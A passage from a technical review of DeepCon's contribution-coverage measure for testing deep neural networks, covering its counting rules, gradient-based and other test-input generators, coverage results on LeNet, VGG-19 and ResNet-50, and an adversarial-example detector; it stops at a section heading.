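Although Zhou and colleagues give no counting rule for such layers, their totals come out exactly if each pair of an incoming channel and a filter counts as one contribution. In LeNet-1, the first layer has 1 channel and 4 filters, which makes 4 pairs. The second has 4 channels and 12 filters, which makes 48. The last layer connects 588 values to 10 classes with 5,880 weights, and the three figures add up to 5,932. The same rule reproduces all five of the paper's totals:

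| Network | Convolutional pairs | Fully connected weights | Total | Fully connected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 52 | 5,880 | 5,932 | 99.1% |
| LeNet-4 | 102 | 66,696 | 66,798 | 99.8% |
| LeNet-5 | 102 | 105,000 | 105,102 | 99.9% |
| VGG-19 | 2,224,320 | 123,633,664 | 125,857,984 | 98.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 13,385,920 | 2,048,000 | 15,433,920 | 13.3% |

The paper does not list the layer sizes, so this calculation uses each network's standard sizes. Five exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. The totals do not fit Du and colleagues' description of this measure, which treats the elements of a filter as the neurons. If every element counted separately, LeNet-1's total would be 7,180, because its filters have 5 by 5 weights.

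The reconstruction also explains why LeNet-1 has 619 neurons in the DeepCon paper and only 52 in DeepXplore. The 619 matches the sum of 1 input channel, 4 filters, 4 channels after the first pooling step (which shrinks the image), 12 filters, 588 values and 10 outputs. The 52 matches the sum of 4 and 12 filters, 4 and 12 channels after the two pooling steps, and the 10 outputs counted twice, probably before and after the final activation function. Counting this way also gives DeepXplore's totals of 148 for LeNet-4 and 268 for LeNet-5.

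If this is how DeepCon counts, its formula is incomplete for convolutional layers. The formula multiplies one output by one weight, but a pair in LeNet-1 involves 25 weights at hundreds of positions in the image. Some rule must reduce all these products to one number. If the rule is an average, positive and negative products at different positions can cancel out, whereas with a maximum, a strong match anywhere in the image is enough to cover the pair. Two testers who followed the paper could therefore compute different coverage for the same network.

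The first layer of the LeNet networks has only one incoming channel, so each filter would receive a single contribution, and the normalisation would divide zero by zero on every image. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless chart coverage for this layer, so their program must use a rule that the paper does not give.

The layers with the most contributions dominate a network's score. About 98% of VGG-19's contributions are in its three fully connected layers, with 82% in the first alone. A test set that covered all the fully connected contributions but only half of the convolutional ones would still score 99.1%. In ResNet-50, the convolutional layers hold 87% of the contributions. Because the two networks' total scores largely reflect different kinds of layer, coverage of individual layers is a better basis for comparison.

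### Weights that change with the input

Contribution coverage relies on weights that stay fixed after training. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, also use weights that the network computes afresh for each input. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. Its attention layers then combine information from different tokens:

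$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}(x)\, v_j(x)$$

Here $v_j$ is a vector computed from token $j$, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, and $z_i$ is the result for token $i$. Each term in the sum has the form of a contribution, but both of its factors depend on the input $x$. The attention weight also links two positions in a text, and the same positions hold different words in another text, so the weight is not a lasting property of one connection.

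Zhou and colleagues did not test transformers, and their definition could extend to these models in more than one way. A tester could count only the weights that training fixes, such as those that compute $v_j$. These weights act on every token, so the measure would need a rule for combining tokens, as it does for positions in an image. It would also not record which tokens had influenced which.

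Alternatively, a tester could treat each attention weight as the weight of a connection. The number of connections would then grow with the square of the text's length, so the coverage formula would have no fixed total to divide by. A connection might also be uncovered only because no test was long enough to contain both of the positions it links.

*TensorFuzz* (2018) raised the difficulty with attention before DeepCon, objecting that existing coverage measures had no obvious extension to it. Its own method, which does not require deciding what a connection is, stores the neuron outputs that each input produces and counts a new input as extra coverage if its outputs are far enough from all those stored.

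Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022) proposed MNCOVER, a measure specifically for transformers, in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*. It is the only such measure in the survey by Guo and colleagues, whose literature search ran to April 2025. According to the survey, MNCOVER divides the range of values observed in training into sections and measures the share of sections that the tests reach. It does this for token representations and attention weights, after filtering out less relevant tokens and token pairs.

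Sekhon and colleagues used MNCOVER to shrink test suites from CheckList, a method that tests a language model's behaviour without looking inside it. They removed more than 60% of the tests on average and kept the failing ones. This is some evidence that coverage of attention layers is useful, but it is not direct evidence about contributions, because MNCOVER measures attention weights without multiplying them by the signals they carry.

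## Generating inputs by gradient ascent

Guo and colleagues describe the usual search for inputs that raise coverage as a loop. A generator alters seeds, runs the network on the results, and uses the measured coverage to decide which seeds to alter next or in which direction to alter them. To choose a direction, gradient ascent treats the value of one uncovered neuron or contribution as a function of the input, then moves the input so that this value rises.

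### DeepXplore's joint objective

Pei and colleagues first used gradient ascent in this way for neuron coverage, in DeepXplore. It searches for inputs that make several networks trained for the same task disagree and that also activate a neuron no earlier test has activated. They combine the two aims because high coverage alone may reveal few errors, while a search for disagreement alone may keep finding the same fault.

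The seed must be an input that all the networks assign to the same class $c$. DeepXplore picks one network, $j$, at random and tries to make it abandon class $c$ while the others keep it:

$$obj_1(x) = \sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c]$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$, and $\lambda_1$ sets how strongly the search lowers network $j$'s confidence. DeepXplore then picks an inactive neuron $n$, whose output is $f_n(x)$, and adds it to the objective:

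$$obj(x) = obj_1(x) + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

A larger $\lambda_2$ gives coverage more weight relative to disagreement. At each step, the generator computes the gradient of this sum with respect to the input and adds a multiple of it to the input. It stops when network $j$ disagrees with the others, even if neuron $n$ has not been activated. It then saves the input and records which neurons the input activated.

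Disagreement also removes the need for labels. If one network classifies a picture as a car and another classifies it as a face, at least one of them is wrong. However, the tester needs several networks for the same task, and the method cannot reveal an error that they all make.

Pei and colleagues also restrict how an image may change, by editing the gradient before each step. Under the lighting constraint, all pixels become brighter or darker by the same amount, depending on the mean of the gradient. Another constraint confines the changes to one rectangle, and a third lets the search darken only small patches, to imitate dirt on a lens. These rules keep the images closer to what a camera might record, but they prevent the search from following the full gradient.

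### DeepCon-Gen step by step

DeepCon-Gen, the generator that Zhou and colleagues built for contribution coverage, needs only one network. Activating a contribution also requires activating its receiving neuron, so the objective adds the contribution $u(x)$ to the output $n(x)$ of that neuron, with a cap on each:

$$obj(x) = \min(u(x),\, p_{con}) + \min(n(x),\, p_{out})$$

The algorithm runs as follows:

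1. Take the next seed and pick at random a contribution that no test has activated.
2. Set both caps to a very large number, so that they have no effect at first.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the input, and move the input one step.
4. If the receiving neuron is now activated, lower $p_{out}$ to its current output. If the contribution is now activated, lower $p_{con}$ to its current value.
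5. If both are activated, save the input as a test, update the coverage and go to the next seed. Otherwise return to step 3, or give up on this target once the iteration limit is reached.

The algorithm returns its tests when coverage reaches the level the tester wants. Each seed gets one target per pass, so a tester with more uncovered contributions than seeds has to reuse seeds.

The caps are needed because the two terms have different gradients, and the search could otherwise follow one and neglect the other. Suppose the receiving neuron activates at an output of 0.7, which then becomes its cap. Raising the output to 0.9 adds nothing more to the objective, so the search concentrates on the contribution. If the output falls to 0.6, the objective drops by 0.1 and the search raises the output again.

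On a strict reading of the paper, only one of the caps can do this. A contribution cannot count as activated before its receiving neuron does. By the time the algorithm lowers $p_{con}$, both are therefore activated, and the algorithm saves the input and stops. The cap on the contribution would matter only if step 4 checked only the normalised value, which may be what the program does.

For the step itself, Zhou and colleagues use a variant of the iterative fast gradient sign method. This repeats the attack of Goodfellow and colleagues in small steps, with the coverage objective in place of the loss:

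$$x \leftarrow x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, obj(x)\big)$$

Zhou and colleagues note that other gradient methods would also work. They give no values for $\varepsilon$, the iteration limit or the initial caps, so another tester could not repeat their search exactly.

### A two-input example

A small network shows how the search proceeds. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two hidden neurons whose outputs equal the inputs. The scores for the two classes are

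$$y_1 = x_1 + 0.4x_2 \qquad y_2 = -0.3x_1 + 0.9x_2$$

The seed is (1.0, 0.2), which gives $y_1 = 1.08$ and $y_2 = -0.12$, so the network predicts class 1. The target is the contribution of $x_2$ to $y_2$, which is $0.9x_2$. While the caps have no effect, the objective is

$$0.9x_2 + (-0.3x_1 + 0.9x_2) = -0.3x_1 + 1.8x_2$$

Its gradient is (−0.3, 1.8). With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, every step lowers $x_1$ by 0.1 and raises $x_2$ by 0.1:

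| Steps | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Target contribution | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 1.08 | −0.12 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 2 |

After seven steps, $y_2$ is larger than $y_1$, the target counts as activated, and the search ends. The predicted class has changed as well.

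That change was required for success. The other contribution to $y_2$ is negative throughout, so the target's normalised value is already 1 on the seed. The only unmet condition was that $y_2$ be the largest output, which means the network predicts class 2.

### Rising values, uncovered target

Changing the weight of −0.3 to +0.3 gives $y_2 = 0.3x_1 + 0.9x_2$, and the objective becomes $0.3x_1 + 1.8x_2$. Both entries of its gradient are positive, so each step raises both inputs. After seven steps from the same seed, the input is (1.7, 0.9). The target contribution has risen from 0.18 to 0.81 and $y_2$ from 0.48 to 1.32, as intended. But $y_1$ has risen from 1.08 to 2.06, which increases its lead over $y_2$ from 0.60 to 0.74, and more steps would increase it further.

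Restricting the inputs to the range from 0 to 1, as for pixels, does not help, because the search then ends at (1, 1), where $y_1$ is 1.4 and $y_2$ is 1.2. Yet the target is easy to reach. At (0.3, 0.9), where the first search ended, $y_1$ is 0.66 and $y_2$ is 0.90.

The search fails because the objective raises raw values, whereas activation depends on how a value compares with others. Subtracting the rival output, $y_1$, from the objective would correct this. The gradient would become (−0.7, 1.4), and the search would reach the target in six steps.

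Many classifiers avoid this failure in the output layer by using softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. One probability can rise only if others fall, so the output is already a relative value. With softmax, DeepCon-Gen would lower $x_1$ in this example and succeed. Hidden layers have no such constraint, so if $y_1$ and $y_2$ are hidden ReLU neurons connected to the predicted class with weights of 1, $y_2$ again counts as activated only when it exceeds $y_1$, and the search fails with the same numbers.

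The example has only two neurons, which makes the problem look worse than it usually is. In a wide layer at threshold 0, a contribution only has to exceed the lowest one. The mismatch matters more at high thresholds, where a contribution has to be close to the largest.

Negative weights also make the search harder. Suppose the target has a weight of −0.5 and the sending neuron has an output of 0.4, so the contribution is −0.2. Raising the contribution means pushing the sending neuron's output towards 0, where the contribution vanishes and the normalisation excludes it. At threshold 0, the search may still succeed before the output reaches 0, once some other contribution is lower than the target's. At a high threshold, another contribution would have to become strongly negative, but the objective's second term works against this by raising the receiving neuron's sum.

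ReLU can also keep the search from starting. If the sending and receiving neurons both have negative sums on the seed, their outputs and gradients are 0, so the input stays the same until the iteration limit. In DeepXplore, the disagreement term still changes the input in this case, which may activate the target neuron.

### Missing safeguards

DeepCon-Gen's objective does not use the seed's label, and the algorithm stops as soon as the target is activated, whether or not the prediction is wrong. Wrong predictions are therefore a side effect of the search, except where the target itself requires a change of class. Zhou and colleagues say that the generator's main purpose is not to craft adversarial examples, but they use the share of its tests that are adversarial as evidence that the measure can expose defects.

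The published algorithm also sets no limit on how far the input may move from the seed. In $k$ steps, each number in the input can change by up to $k\varepsilon$, and in the two-input example both changed by 0.7. The standard iterative attack clips the image after every step to keep each pixel within a set distance of its original value. Zhou and colleagues do not say whether their variant also clips the image.

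Without a limit, the seed's label may no longer be right for the final input. Suppose the two input values are the brightness of two lamps, and the correct class is the brighter lamp. The seed (1.0, 0.2) belongs to class 1, but the final input (0.3, 0.9) belongs to class 2, so the network's new answer is correct. DeepCon-Gen has no step to detect this.

Other generators include such safeguards. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a loop that can also choose its changes by gradient. If a change takes the input outside an allowed region, the loop moves it back, then checks whether the network's output violates a stated property. It keeps inputs that violate the property or activate a new neuron. The loop measures neuron coverage, but both safeguards would work equally well with contributions. The tester would still have to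 choose a region small enough to preserve the label.

### Solving for the input

Gradient ascent moves toward a target step by step and may never reach it. Constraint solving instead computes an input that satisfies a stated set of conditions. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) adapted a method from program testing that alternates between running concrete inputs and solving symbolic constraints, in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*. Several of them had also proposed sign-sign coverage.

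Their tool, DeepConcolic, first runs the existing tests and finds the uncovered requirement that one of them comes closest to meeting. For neuron coverage, this means activating the inactive neuron whose sum before ReLU is closest to turning positive, after correcting for differences in scale between layers. The tool then uses linear programming, as in the work on sign-sign coverage. It keeps the on-off pattern of the layers before the target neuron, requires the target to be on, and looks for the input closest to the chosen test.

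DeepConcolic accepts the new input only if it lies within a set distance of an input with a known label. It then compares the network's prediction for the new input with the label of the nearest labelled input. This comparison relies on the assumption that nearby inputs belong to the same class.

The method can handle the relative conditions that DeepCon-Gen fails on in the altered example, where $y_2 > y_1$ means $x_2 > 1.4x_1$. A solver that minimised the largest change to any input would stop just past (0.5, 0.7), with each input changed by slightly more than 0.5. This use extends the original idea, since DeepConcolic predates contribution coverage.

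The experiments began from a single image. On an MNIST network, DeepConcolic reached 97.6% neuron coverage when it limited the largest change to any pixel, while DeepXplore reached between 80.8% and 82.7%, depending on its image constraint. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, DeepConcolic reached 85.0% with the same kind of limit and 98.6% when it limited the number of changed pixels, while DeepXplore reached at most 83.3%.

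The higher coverage took far more time. DeepXplore finished within seconds, while Sun and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours. They show that deciding whether any test set can meet a given requirement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Because the approach relies on a solver, Zhou and colleagues doubt that it scales to large networks.

High coverage did not reliably produce errors either. On MNIST, 13.9% of DeepConcolic's neuron-coverage tests were adversarial examples when the limit was on how much each pixel could change, but only 0.5% were when the limit was on how many pixels could change. On CIFAR-10 the order was reversed, with 0.8% and 5.6%. The share of adversarial examples thus depends heavily on which changes the generator may make, even with the same coverage measure.

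### Learning which neurons to target

DeepXplore and DeepCon-Gen pick their targets at random. Lee, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy*, kept gradient ascent but had the generator learn which neurons to target during testing. Their tool, Adapt, describes each neuron by 29 yes-or-no features, such as its position in the network, whether a test has already activated it, and how its weights rank. A strategy assigns a number to each feature, and a neuron's score is the sum of the numbers for the features it has. Adapt targets the ten highest-scoring neurons at once.

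Adapt begins with 100 random strategies and records which neurons each one covers. It then selects 50 strategies from its most recent 300 records, favouring a small group that together covers the most. To create a new strategy, it takes two of these, copies each number at random from one or the other, and adds a little noise. Adapt keeps an altered input only if it covers something new and stays within a set distance of the seed.

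With an hour per seed on VGG-19, Adapt averaged 67.8% neuron coverage, compared with 49.5% for the next best tool. The comparison covered only ten seeds for each large network, but Adapt also led on the other three networks. No fixed strategy did consistently well. For top-$k$ neuron coverage on two LeNet networks, choosing neurons at random beat every earlier tool in the comparison.

Adapt uses weights as hints about which neurons to target, whereas DeepCon includes them in what it measures. Adapt's three most favoured features included weights ranked between the top 20% and 30% on LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, and weights in the top 10% on ResNet-50. This suggests that large weights alone do not identify the most useful targets.

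The number of wrong predictions may also be a poor measure of how varied the errors are. On VGG-19, a version of the earlier tool DLFuzz that always chose the most activated neurons found about 4,700 adversarial inputs per seed, but these led to only nine different wrong labels across all ten seeds. Adapt found about 5,300 per seed, which led to 265 different wrong labels.

Lee and colleagues tuned Adapt's settings by hand, including the number of neurons per step. With three, the inputs barely changed, and with thirty they often moved too far from the seed. Applying Adapt to contributions would require far more scoring. VGG-19 has thousands of times as many contributions as neurons, so a tester would probably have to score only a sample of them. If Adapt simply raised the contributions' raw values, it would also have the same mismatch described above.

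### Searching without gradients

A search that only compares coverage scores has no such mismatch, because it needs no formula to stand in for activation. Li, Wong and colleagues (2024) use evolutionary algorithms of this kind in *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*. They count DeepCon-Gen among the gradient methods, which they criticize for depending too much on gradient quality.

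Each candidate in the search specifies which regions of an image to change, whether to adjust brightness, contrast or blur in each, and by how much. The algorithm scores candidates on three finer neuron measures: $k$-multisection coverage, neuron boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage. These can conflict, since an output outside a neuron's recorded range cannot also hit a section within that range. The algorithm therefore favours candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on all three measures, and combines and alters them to form the next generation.

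Li and colleagues let a recipe change pixels to any valid value if it alters only a small share of them. If it alters more, no pixel may change by more than a set amount. When a candidate breaks these limits, a separate local search can replace it. The search changes one region at a time and continues only while coverage rises.

On VGG-19, the best version of the new method raised $k$-multisection coverage from 22.3% to 49.9%, while two tools that alter images at random reached 41.6% and 42.9%. The share of adversarial examples differed less, at 52.2% for the new method and 48.4% for TensorFuzz, one of the random tools. The experiments include no gradient-based generator, so they do not test the objection to gradients.

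The slowest version took almost 800 minutes on VGG-19. With 40 candidates over 40 generations, the search evaluates about 1,600 recipes for each batch of images, and contribution coverage would add a backward trace for every image it scores. Random alteration was the fastest method in the comparison, but it covered less.

In *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing*, Huang, Sun and colleagues propose NSGen, another generator guided by neurons instead of connections. NSGen identifies the neurons that are critical to a decision and describes in words what they respond to. It combines these descriptions into readable decision paths and uses the similarity between the paths of the original and altered inputs to guide the search. They report that it triggered 21.4% to 61.2% more faults than the best earlier coverage criterion. Like DeepCon, NSGen follows a decision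 through the network, but it selects inputs by comparing paths instead of trying to cover every connection.

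## Coverage measured on existing test sets

Zhou and colleagues applied DeepCon to existing images before generating any inputs. They ran three LeNet networks on the 10,000 MNIST test images. For VGG-19 and ResNet-50, they drew 5,000 images at random from the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They fed in the images gradually, starting with 100, and recorded contribution coverage at thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

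### Growth as images are added

Judging by the scales of the paper's charts, the first 100 images cover very roughly 86% to 96% of the contributions at threshold 0, depending on the network. Thousands of further images cover most of the rest, at a slowing rate. The slowdown is weak evidence for Zhou and colleagues' inference that the remaining contributions are harder to activate, because any count of distinct items slows as the items run out.

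To compare contribution coverage with neuron coverage, the DeepCon paper sets both thresholds to zero so that each measure counts about the same number of neurons. Neuron coverage rises faster. On 100 images, ResNet-50 reaches about 98% neuron coverage but less than 88% contribution coverage. The paper attributes this difference to DeepCon's use of weights as well as outputs.

For ResNet-50, a simpler cause explains most of the gap. Only the predicted class counts in the output layer, so 100 images can reach at most 100 of the 1,000 classes. At least 90% of the last layer's 2,048,000 contributions therefore stay uncovered. This 90% makes up 11.9% of the network's 15,433,920 contributions, so 100 images could not have scored above 88.1%, whatever the weights. The chart's scale suggests that the measured value lies just below this limit, which would mean that the images covered nearly all the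 contributions they could.

### Higher thresholds and deeper layers

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.25 barely changes the coverage curves for the LeNet networks and VGG-19. Coverage falls much further between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. Zhou and colleagues conclude that only a few neurons with large contributions influence a prediction, or even determine it.

The measurements do not show this, because a normalised contribution is not a share of the neuron's total. Suppose a neuron receives one contribution of 1 and 99 others between 0.1 and 0.3, averaging 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, only the first counts as activated, but it supplies less than 5% of the total of 20.8.

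Coverage also tends to fall towards the output, though not at every layer. In VGG-19 at a threshold of 0.5, the 5,000 images cover 93.54% of all contributions but 75.56% of those entering the second-to-last layer and 6.01% of those entering the last. The whole-network figure stays high because these two layers hold only about a sixth of the contributions.

The figure of 93.54% can be right even though the labels on the corresponding chart stop at 80%, because other charts in the paper also extend past their last label. For example, the labels for LeNet-1 at threshold 0 stop at 98%, but the paper's own counts put its final coverage at 99.2%.

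The layer figures also support 93.54%. The last two layers have 16,777,216 and 4,096,000 incoming contributions. At the stated coverage, about 7.95 million of these are uncovered, or 6.3% of the network's total, so overall coverage cannot exceed 93.7%. The reported figure is just below that limit, so the other layers are about 99.8% covered even at this threshold.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall in coverage with depth to early layers responding to simple patterns that many images share. Another cause is that the backward trace usually fans out on its way to the input, so each image has far fewer chances to cover late contributions than early ones.

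Sample size matters for the same reason. The VGG-19 measurement used about five images per class, while the MNIST test set has about a thousand. The 6.01% coverage in VGG-19's last layer amounts to about 246 of the 4,096 contributions into each class neuron.

### What ordinary images leave uncovered

The paper does not list the final coverage at threshold 0, but it gives the number of contributions and neurons that the test images left uncovered. Dividing these by the totals gives the following:

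| Network | Uncovered contributions | Contribution coverage | Uncovered neurons | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 47 | 99.21% | 1 | 99.84% |
| LeNet-4 | 474 | 99.29% | 0 | 100% |
| LeNet-5 | 223 | 99.79% | 0 | 100% |
| VGG-19 | 1,875,097 | 98.51% | 22 | 99.95% |
| ResNet-50 | 40,579 | 99.74% | 14 | 99.97% |

Ordinary test data reach nearly full coverage on both measures, and the two scores differ by at most 1.5 percentage points for any network. At this threshold, contribution coverage can hardly distinguish a good large test set from a mediocre one. However, it leaves a test generator far more uncovered targets, 40,579 in ResNet-50 compared with 14 for neuron coverage.

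Some of those targets may be uncovered only because of which photographs the sample happened to include. If all classes are equally common, a random sample of 5,000 images will miss about seven of the 1,000 classes. Each class that ResNet-50 never predicts leaves 2,048 contributions uncovered, so seven such classes would account for about a third of the 40,579 targets. Adding one photograph of each missing class could cover many of these contributions without exposing any error.

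A tester can avoid saturation by raising the threshold, which also works for neuron coverage, as Pei and colleagues' LeNet scores at a threshold of 0.75 show. The rule for selecting connections matters even more. In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) also trace connections back from the predicted class. For each active neuron, they keep the smallest set of incoming contributions that adds up to at least half of the neuron's value before its activation function. Combined over all the training images, these sets included only 13.8% of the connections in LeNet-5 and 22.2% in ResNet-50. The two papers seem to count convolutional connections differently, so the comparison with the table is rough, but the gap suggests that DeepCon saturates at threshold 0 because its rule admits so many contributions, rather than because it counts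 connections.

### Why a stricter measure need not find more faults

Zhou and colleagues treat the slower growth of contribution coverage as a strength, because a measure that grows slowly can distinguish more test inputs. But inputs can differ in ways unrelated to errors. For example, a measure that counts every combination of a pixel and one of 256 brightness levels would have 200,704 units for MNIST's 784-pixel images. The test set would leave many of these units uncovered, because the corners of the images are practically always black. A tester could cover more units by adding digits with grey corners, but would learn very little about how well the network recognizes digits.

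Contribution coverage is at least tied to the network's computation, and in ReLU networks full contribution coverage guarantees full neuron coverage at threshold 0. However, such a guarantee does not establish which measure finds more faults. *A formal analysis of the fault-detecting ability of testing methods* (Frankl and Weyuker, 1993) showed this for ordinary software.

For example, one rule might require a test set to contain an animal, and a stricter rule might require a cat. Every test set that satisfies the stricter rule also satisfies the other. But if the network makes errors only on dogs, a tester who picks one cat will never find an error, though a tester who picks one animal at random might.

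The outcome changes if the tester draws images at random and uses the rule only to decide when to stop. On the same sequence of images, a tester who waits for a cat never stops sooner than one who waits for any animal. The tester therefore finds at least as many errors with the stricter rule, but any advantage comes from running more tests. A fair comparison of two coverage measures has to hold the number of tests fixed.

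In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) found that, for ordinary programs and with the number of tests held fixed, code coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with the ability to detect faults. Stricter forms of coverage were no more informative. These results may not carry over to neural networks, but they are a reason to ask for direct evidence.

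A full score on a weak measure is also little evidence that a network behaves correctly. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought neuron coverage close to 100%, and notes that testers can still find misbehaviour in rare cases after coverage is complete. This is a good argument against stopping at full neuron coverage, but it doesn't show that contributions are the right replacement. Because the MNIST images are labelled, Zhou and colleagues could have used their DeepCon measurements to check whether the images that added contribution coverage were misclassified more often than the rest, but they report no such comparison.

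### Detecting adversarial examples

An experiment tested whether activated contributions can distinguish adversarial examples from normal images. The idea builds on Pei and colleagues' observation that images of the same class tend to activate the same neurons. If a network misclassifies an altered 3 as an 8, it may do so through connections that real 8s seldom use.

The detector works as follows:

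1. For each class $c$, trace the activated contributions of every correctly classified training image and pool their connections into one set, $C_c$.
2. Trace the new input $x$ to get its own set of active connections, $C(x)$.
3. Compute the share of $C(x)$ that also belongs to the set for the input's class, presumably the predicted one.
4. Flag the input as adversarial if this share is below a cutoff $\gamma$:

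$$\frac{|C(x) \cap C_c|}{|C(x)|} < \gamma$$

If an input has 1,000 active connections and 940 of them are in the class set, the share is 0.94, and a cutoff of 0.95 flags the input.

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues built a version based on neuron outputs. It selects as many active neurons as DeepCon does, then counts every pair of active neurons in adjacent layers as a connection. Ten active neurons in one layer and eight in the next give 80 connections, even if some of them carry almost no signal.

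A higher cutoff catches more adversarial examples but flags more normal images. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots, for every cutoff, the fraction of adversarial examples caught against the fraction of normal images wrongly flagged. The area under this curve (AUC) is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. For this detector, the AUC equals the probability that a random adversarial example has a lower share than a random normal image, with ties counting half.

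Suppose three normal images have shares of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.94, and two adversarial examples have 0.95 and 0.90. When each adversarial example is paired with each normal image, the adversarial example has the lower share in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Flagging every image with a share below 0.96 catches both adversarial examples but also one normal image. Lowering the cutoff to 0.92 avoids flagging the normal image but misses one adversarial example.

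In the experiment, DeepCon's AUC was 0.88 on LeNet-4 and 0.92 on LeNet-5, compared with 0.82 and 0.72 for neuron outputs. Zhou and colleagues report an average lead of 13 percentage points, but the lead was 6 points on LeNet-4 and 20 on LeNet-5, even though the two networks are very similar in design. The paper reports no repeated runs, and a third network could easily give a different gap.

It is also unclear whether the weights produced the lead. DeepCon's version uses weights, but it also traces backward from the predicted class, which the attack has changed, while the neuron version has no such trace. A fairer test of the weights would have used the same backward trace with and without them.

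All the adversarial examples in the DeepCon experiment were made from MNIST images with a targeted form of the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which pushes an image towards a chosen wrong class. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detection methods and advised using strong attacks and more datasets than MNIST. The DeepCon experiment did neither, and it did not include an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to keep the active connections typical of the target class.

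A detector that works well against one attack can do worse against others. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a detector trained on that single-step method had a macro-F1 score of 99.81 out of 100 against it, but 84.39 against a dissimilar attack. Macro-F1 accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. DeepCon's detector learns its class sets from normal images only, so it may transfer better to other attacks, but the DeepCon paper does not test this.

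Two years before DeepCon, Qiu and colleagues published a very similar detector, which DeepCon's reference list omits. It also traces connections from the second most likely class, which for an adversarial example is often the original one. Against five attacks that succeed if the network predicts any wrong class, its AUC was between 0.92 and 0.95 on LeNet-5. On ImageNet, it was mostly 0.85 to 0.89 for two larger networks, with a low of 0.82 for one iterative attack. Connections traced from the prediction therefore carry information about adversarial changes to photographs as well as digits, though detection is less accurate on photographs.

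DeepCon's version is no longer competitive as a detector. *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (2024) reports an average AUC for its own method of 0.998 on MNIST and 0.945 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Current evaluations are also broader. For example, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses four attacks and includes both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

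Even a perfect detector of this type would be little evidence that coverage is a useful guide to testing, because the detector compares an input with one class, while coverage pools the connections of all classes. Suppose the network classifies an altered photograph of a dog as a cat. Many of the photograph's active connections may be typical of dogs and rare for cats, so the detector flags it. But if earlier photographs of dogs and cats covered all these connections, the altered photograph does not raise contribution coverage, and a tester who keeps only inputs that do would discard it.

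## Experiments that generate test inputs

Generating new inputs tests contribution coverage more directly than measuring the coverage of existing ones. Zhou and colleagues used DeepCon-Gen to generate tests for the contributions that their test images had left uncovered, and the networks mispredicted 62.6% of these tests. Du and colleagues later ran a similar experiment on recurrent networks.

### DeepCon-Gen's results by network

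The main experiment used a contribution threshold of 0:

| Network | Uncovered contributions | Attempted | Activated | Misprediction rate | Mispredictions / tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 47 | 47 | 80.85% | 84.21% | 32 / 38 |
| LeNet-4 | 474 | 474 | 97.68% | 11.44% | 53 / 463 |
| LeNet-5 | 223 | 223 | 97.31% | 20.28% | 44 / 217 |
| VGG-19 | 1,875,097 | 100,000 | 96.47% | 99.88% | about 96,350 / 96,470 |
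| ResNet-50 | 40,579 | 40,579 | 95.88% | 97.24% | about 37,830 / 38,910 |

The DeepCon paper gives percentages rather than numbers of tests. The last column is based on the assumption that each activated contribution produced one test, because the algorithm saves one input for each target it reaches.

The figure of 62.6% is the unweighted average of the five misprediction rates, so LeNet-1's 38 tests count as much as VGG-19's 96,000, and the figure isn't representative of any one network. Pooling all the tests would give about 98.7%, almost entirely because of the two large networks. Pooling only the three LeNet networks gives 129 mispredictions in 718 tests, or 18%.

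The paper's text and table also disagree on misprediction rates. The text gives 84.21% for VGG-19 and 99.84% for ResNet-50, while the table gives 99.88% and 97.24%. The table is probably right, because its figures average 62.6% and those in the text would average 60.0%. The text's figure for VGG-19 is also the same as the one for LeNet-1, which suggests a copying error.

For VGG-19, Zhou and colleagues attempted only 100,000 of the 1,875,097 uncovered contributions, or about 5%. They chose contributions with larger connection weights in the deepest few layers. A large positive weight makes a contribution easier to raise, so the success rate of 96.47% may not hold for the other 95%. Reaching these targets raised the network's total coverage by less than a tenth of a percentage point, unless the tests also activated many other contributions.

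On the other networks, DeepCon-Gen came close to full coverage. It left at most about 1,670 contributions uncovered in ResNet-50, 11 in LeNet-4, 6 in LeNet-5 and 9 in LeNet-1. Some of these may be impossible to activate. Others may only have needed a different seed or more steps, and a search that stops at an iteration limit does not distinguish the two cases.

### Higher thresholds

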